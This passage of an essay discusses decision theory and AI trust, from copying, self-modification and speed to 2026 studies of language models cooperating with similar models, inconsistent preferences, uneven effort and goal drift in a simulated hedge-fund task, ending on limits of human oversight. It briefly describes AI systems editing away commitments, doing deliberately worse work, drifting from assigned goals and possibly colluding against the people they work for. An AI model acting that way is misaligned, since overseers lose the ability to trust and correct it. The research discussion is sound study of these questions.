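Copying makes value drift easier to manage. If he could be copied, the Russian could store a version of himself at twenty, wake it at forty and ask it about the land. The stored version would know nothing about farming, so the two might still disagree, but nobody would have to guess what the young man wanted. Self-trust gets harder in one respect, because people rely on friends to notice when their judgement has gone wrong. If ten friends each had an independent 30% chance of missing a mistake, all ten would miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies that reason identically would all miss it 30% of the time. For ontology shift, Wei Dai's worries about copied and merged minds would become practical.

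People can see only part of one another's intentions, but anyone with access to a program can inspect all of it. At present, though, nobody can tell from the billions of numbers in a large trained network what it will do in a new situation. If they could, honest programs would benefit, as honest traders do when their partners judge them correctly. A program could prove it was honest by showing its code, as long as it could also prove that this was the code running.

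An agent that can read its successor's code can demand a proof that the successor is reliable, and then it faces the Löbian obstacle. It could avoid the obstacle, as people do, by accepting tests and a good track record instead of a proof.

Cheap self-modification would solve Parfit's traveller's problem and then bring it back. A program that could edit itself might make itself honest and get the lift, but once home it could edit itself again and keep the money. A driver who foresaw the second edit would leave it in the desert. Guilt makes people trustworthy partly because they can't switch it off. Self-modification also makes value drift and self-trust harder, since every edit is another chance to change something by mistake. (For the moment, developers make most of the changes to AI systems by training them, so a system's successor is usually someone else's work.)

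Suppose an AI system thinks 100 times as fast as a person. If its values drift with the amount of thinking it does, thirty years' worth of drift would take about 110 days. Legislators had decades to work out what death meant after the invention of the ventilator, but a fast system might go through a change of that size before anyone began to respond. Speed does help with one part of self-trust, because the system could reconsider a decision for as long as a person would in a week and finish in an hour and forty minutes.

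An agent strong enough to take what it wants gets it whether or not others trust it, so more power would make being predicted less of a problem for the agent and more of a problem for everybody else. Power also removes the usual protections against value drift and weak self-trust. The Filipino savers needed a bank that would refuse to hand over their money, and the Russian needed a wife and a legal system that could refuse him. An agent that nobody is strong enough to refuse can't bind itself that way.

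The five differences would matter even if "perfect rationality" is meaningless, as the sceptic who compared intelligence to fitness suspected.

### Machines that work against habits

People's rules of thumb do well partly because nobody designed most of the situations where people use them. Slot machines are an exception. Suppose a woman bets five cents on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 30 cents. She has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes and plays music as if she had won. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much players sweated after each spin and found these disguised losses excited them about as much as real wins did.

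A gambler who bets a dollar every six seconds on a machine that keeps 10% of bets on average loses about $60 an hour. Unlike a laboratory money pump, the machine hides the information she would need to learn from.

The damage falls mostly on a few people. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in its 2010 report *Gambling* that about 4% of adults played gambling machines at least weekly. About 15% of those regular players were problem gamblers, and problem gamblers accounted for around 40% of all the money spent on the machines.

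Most people therefore come to little harm, even from a device that exploits their heuristics, partly because people differ from one another and many find such devices dull. Copies of a program don't differ in this way. Someone with one copy could privately try a million inputs, find one that made it hand over money, and use that input on every other copy. A weakness that ruins one person in a hundred could, in a widely used AI system, affect every copy at once.

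### What a learner picks up from rewards

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical result about what happens when others can predict such a learner. The paper begins with self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, when other drivers can't tell which style the car is using. Careful driving will probably look better, because it causes fewer accidents. But once careful cars are common and everyone knows how they behave, people start cutting them off, as some drivers reportedly do. The test result no longer holds, because other drivers are responding to the car's *policy* (its general way of choosing) as well as to what it does at that moment.

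Their version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows the policy and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is worth 5, so taking one box yields 10*p* on average and taking both yields 5 + 10*p*.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from two boxes | Agent's overall average |
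|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent might start in the second row, keep a running average of the reward from each act, and choose the act with the higher average more often. Taking two boxes always gives 5 more, so the agent does it more and more often. The predictor adjusts, both averages fall, and the agent ends up in the bottom row with half of what it could have had. Its own experience never gives it a reason to switch back.

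Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it selects is the best available, given that the policy is the one others expect. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing whatever it estimates to be best, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take two boxes.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to whichever city he expects you to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the option it currently thinks best can't do this, so its policy keeps changing.

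The theorem does not cover agents that stop experimenting. A learner that has always taken one box in Newcomb's problem, and never tries taking two, has no estimate that would lead it to switch. The same may be true of some honest people, who have never stolen anything and so don't know how easy it would be.

The result counts against the dissolution argument. The learner has no theory of the world and doesn't reason about the predictor. It just repeats what has worked, which is about as simple as a heuristic can be, and it loses half its potential income in a Newcomb-like problem. A critic could answer that an agent that always picks the highest number is still a simple maximizer. That is true, but if an agent that just repeats what has worked counts as a maximizer, fewer agents escape the problem than the argument implied.

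The mathematics also suggests why people do better. If the agent feels guilty about taking the second box, and the guilt lowers its payoff by 6, then two boxes yield 10*p* − 1, which is always less than one box yields. The same learner will now drift towards taking one box, where it earns 10. Feelings like guilt change what the learner finds rewarding, so trial and error leads it towards honesty instead of away from it. A designer could try to do the same by rewarding honesty directly, but she would have to be able to recognise it.

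Large language models are far more complicated than these learners, but a small experiment in 2026 found that training can push them in the same direction. Researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. When one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The researchers scored answers in groups of 16 and reinforced those that did better than their group's average. If half of a group cooperates, the cooperators average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07, so training favours defection, even though all 16 would have scored 1 if they had all cooperated. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. Commercial developers are unlikely to train models on such an artificial game, and the strength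 of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

### Do language models cooperate with their own kind?

Language models are first trained on a great deal of human writing, so some may have picked up human ways of handling these problems, along with philosophers' arguments about them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and had it choose ten times at each level of similarity.

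When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated above that score.

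The models' written reasoning suggests that kindness had little to do with their choices. Nearly all of them argued from their own payoff, and as the score rose, more argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice. This argument resembles the evidential rule, and it makes more sense between copies of a program than between human strangers, because the copies do tend to choose alike.

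Some of the cooperation was a mistake, though. Kundu and colleagues also tested two versions in which they said that the score measured only how well the players' random coin tosses or die rolls had matched. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. A swindler could exploit this tendency by claiming to be similar. The models also tended to overrate their similarity to other models. When they read another model's answers and explanations on a test of expert knowledge, they judged it much more similar to themselves than how often their answers agreed would suggest.

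### Do they want anything consistently?

Regenwetter and colleagues found that people's apparently circular choices usually fit a model in which each person switches between several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report something similar in seven language models. They asked each model to compare every pair among 50 jokes, cities, isotopes or people in moral dilemmas, and varied the wording and the order of the options.

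The first test was whether one ranking plus random error could explain the answers. If so, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were the same. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

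A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, the method found one ranking in Gemma 4 31B and the equivalent of nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method becomes unreliable at around five. The student's adviser would also fail the 70% test, so these results don't show that the models are less consistent than people.

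The findings about people do bear on self-trust in AI systems. A user sees only one answer, and the model might rank the considerations differently in the next. If one copy of a model starts a long task and another finishes it, the second copy may weigh the same considerations differently, even though its code is the same.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, got more orderly results from seven other models. They asked about outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices kept back for testing. A ranking can predict that well and still miss some systematic exceptions, so this result needn't contradict Chawla and colleagues.

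Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations for a competition, and was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which was which, and preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the instructions simply urged the model to try hard, its work won 76.8% of the time, so it had room to improve.

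The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and the outcomes were remote from the task. But the result weakens the worry that such models will defend their goals from change, since a model that doesn't write a better essay for its favourite outcome may not care how the future turns out. However, when the prize would go to a harmful cause, the models that still did the work did it worse. Their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached.

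### Goals that drift during a task

Language models increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves, and they can lose track of their assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated hedge fund portfolio. They were told to maximize profit, but they faced pressure from news and stakeholder messages to cut emissions instead. The paper measures drift as the fraction of the money in stocks that don't serve the assigned goal.

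Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models drifted little or not at all. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and could see all its past decisions. Many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal. Some of the others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't pursue it properly. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

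The models had an assigned goal and may never have cared about it, so this isn't value drift in the full sense. It looks more like someone taking over a colleague's half-finished project and continuing it without asking whether it still makes sense. Models can also continue their own earlier work this way. Researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote its original instructions to say that it should minimize emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version that reasons at length before answering usually switched to minimizing emissions. All the models in the study now have successors, which may behave differently.

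A record of what people have done usually helps them, because it reminds them what they were trying to do and other people hold them to it. These models sometimes went wrong because of the record, since they treated a predecessor's mistakes as evidence of what they should do next. They also had only the transcript to consult, whereas a person who has lost track of her goal can ask a friend who wasn't there.

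### What institutions do for people

A company that hires a bookkeeper checks her references and has the books audited rather than asking her to prove that she is reliable, and she knows that fraud could end her career or send her to prison. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, a team led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that such norms and institutions make delegating to people "tolerably safe". AI systems are not subject to these norms and institutions, and they act fast, on a large scale and in ways that are hard to follow.

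Voudouris and colleagues think the remedy depends largely on people, because people choose the training data, give the feedback and check the results. They name five weaknesses in this supervision. People's judgement is biased and changes with context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise.

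The human evidence also applies to AI because the people who train AI systems are heuristic agents with these weaknesses. If a rater's preference between two answers depends on which one she reads first, the system may learn from that too. People's trouble reasoning about what would have happened matters most for prediction, since a supervisor wants to know how a system would behave in situations that haven't arisen, much as the driver wanted to know what the traveller would do at home.

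Limited attention is easier to quantify. If 100 AI agents each take 10,000 actions a day and a supervisor can check 200 of those actions, she sees one in 5,000. An auditor who saw one invoice in 5,000 might still deter a bookkeeper from fraud, because the bookkeeper has a career to lose. It is much less clear what an AI agent has to lose, unless its training has made it avoid the penalties a supervisor can impose.

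A company could use other AI systems as auditors, since they can read as fast as the bookkeeper writes. If the auditors are copies of the bookkeeper, they will probably miss the mistakes it misses. Kundu and colleagues add that similar systems might collude against the people they work for.
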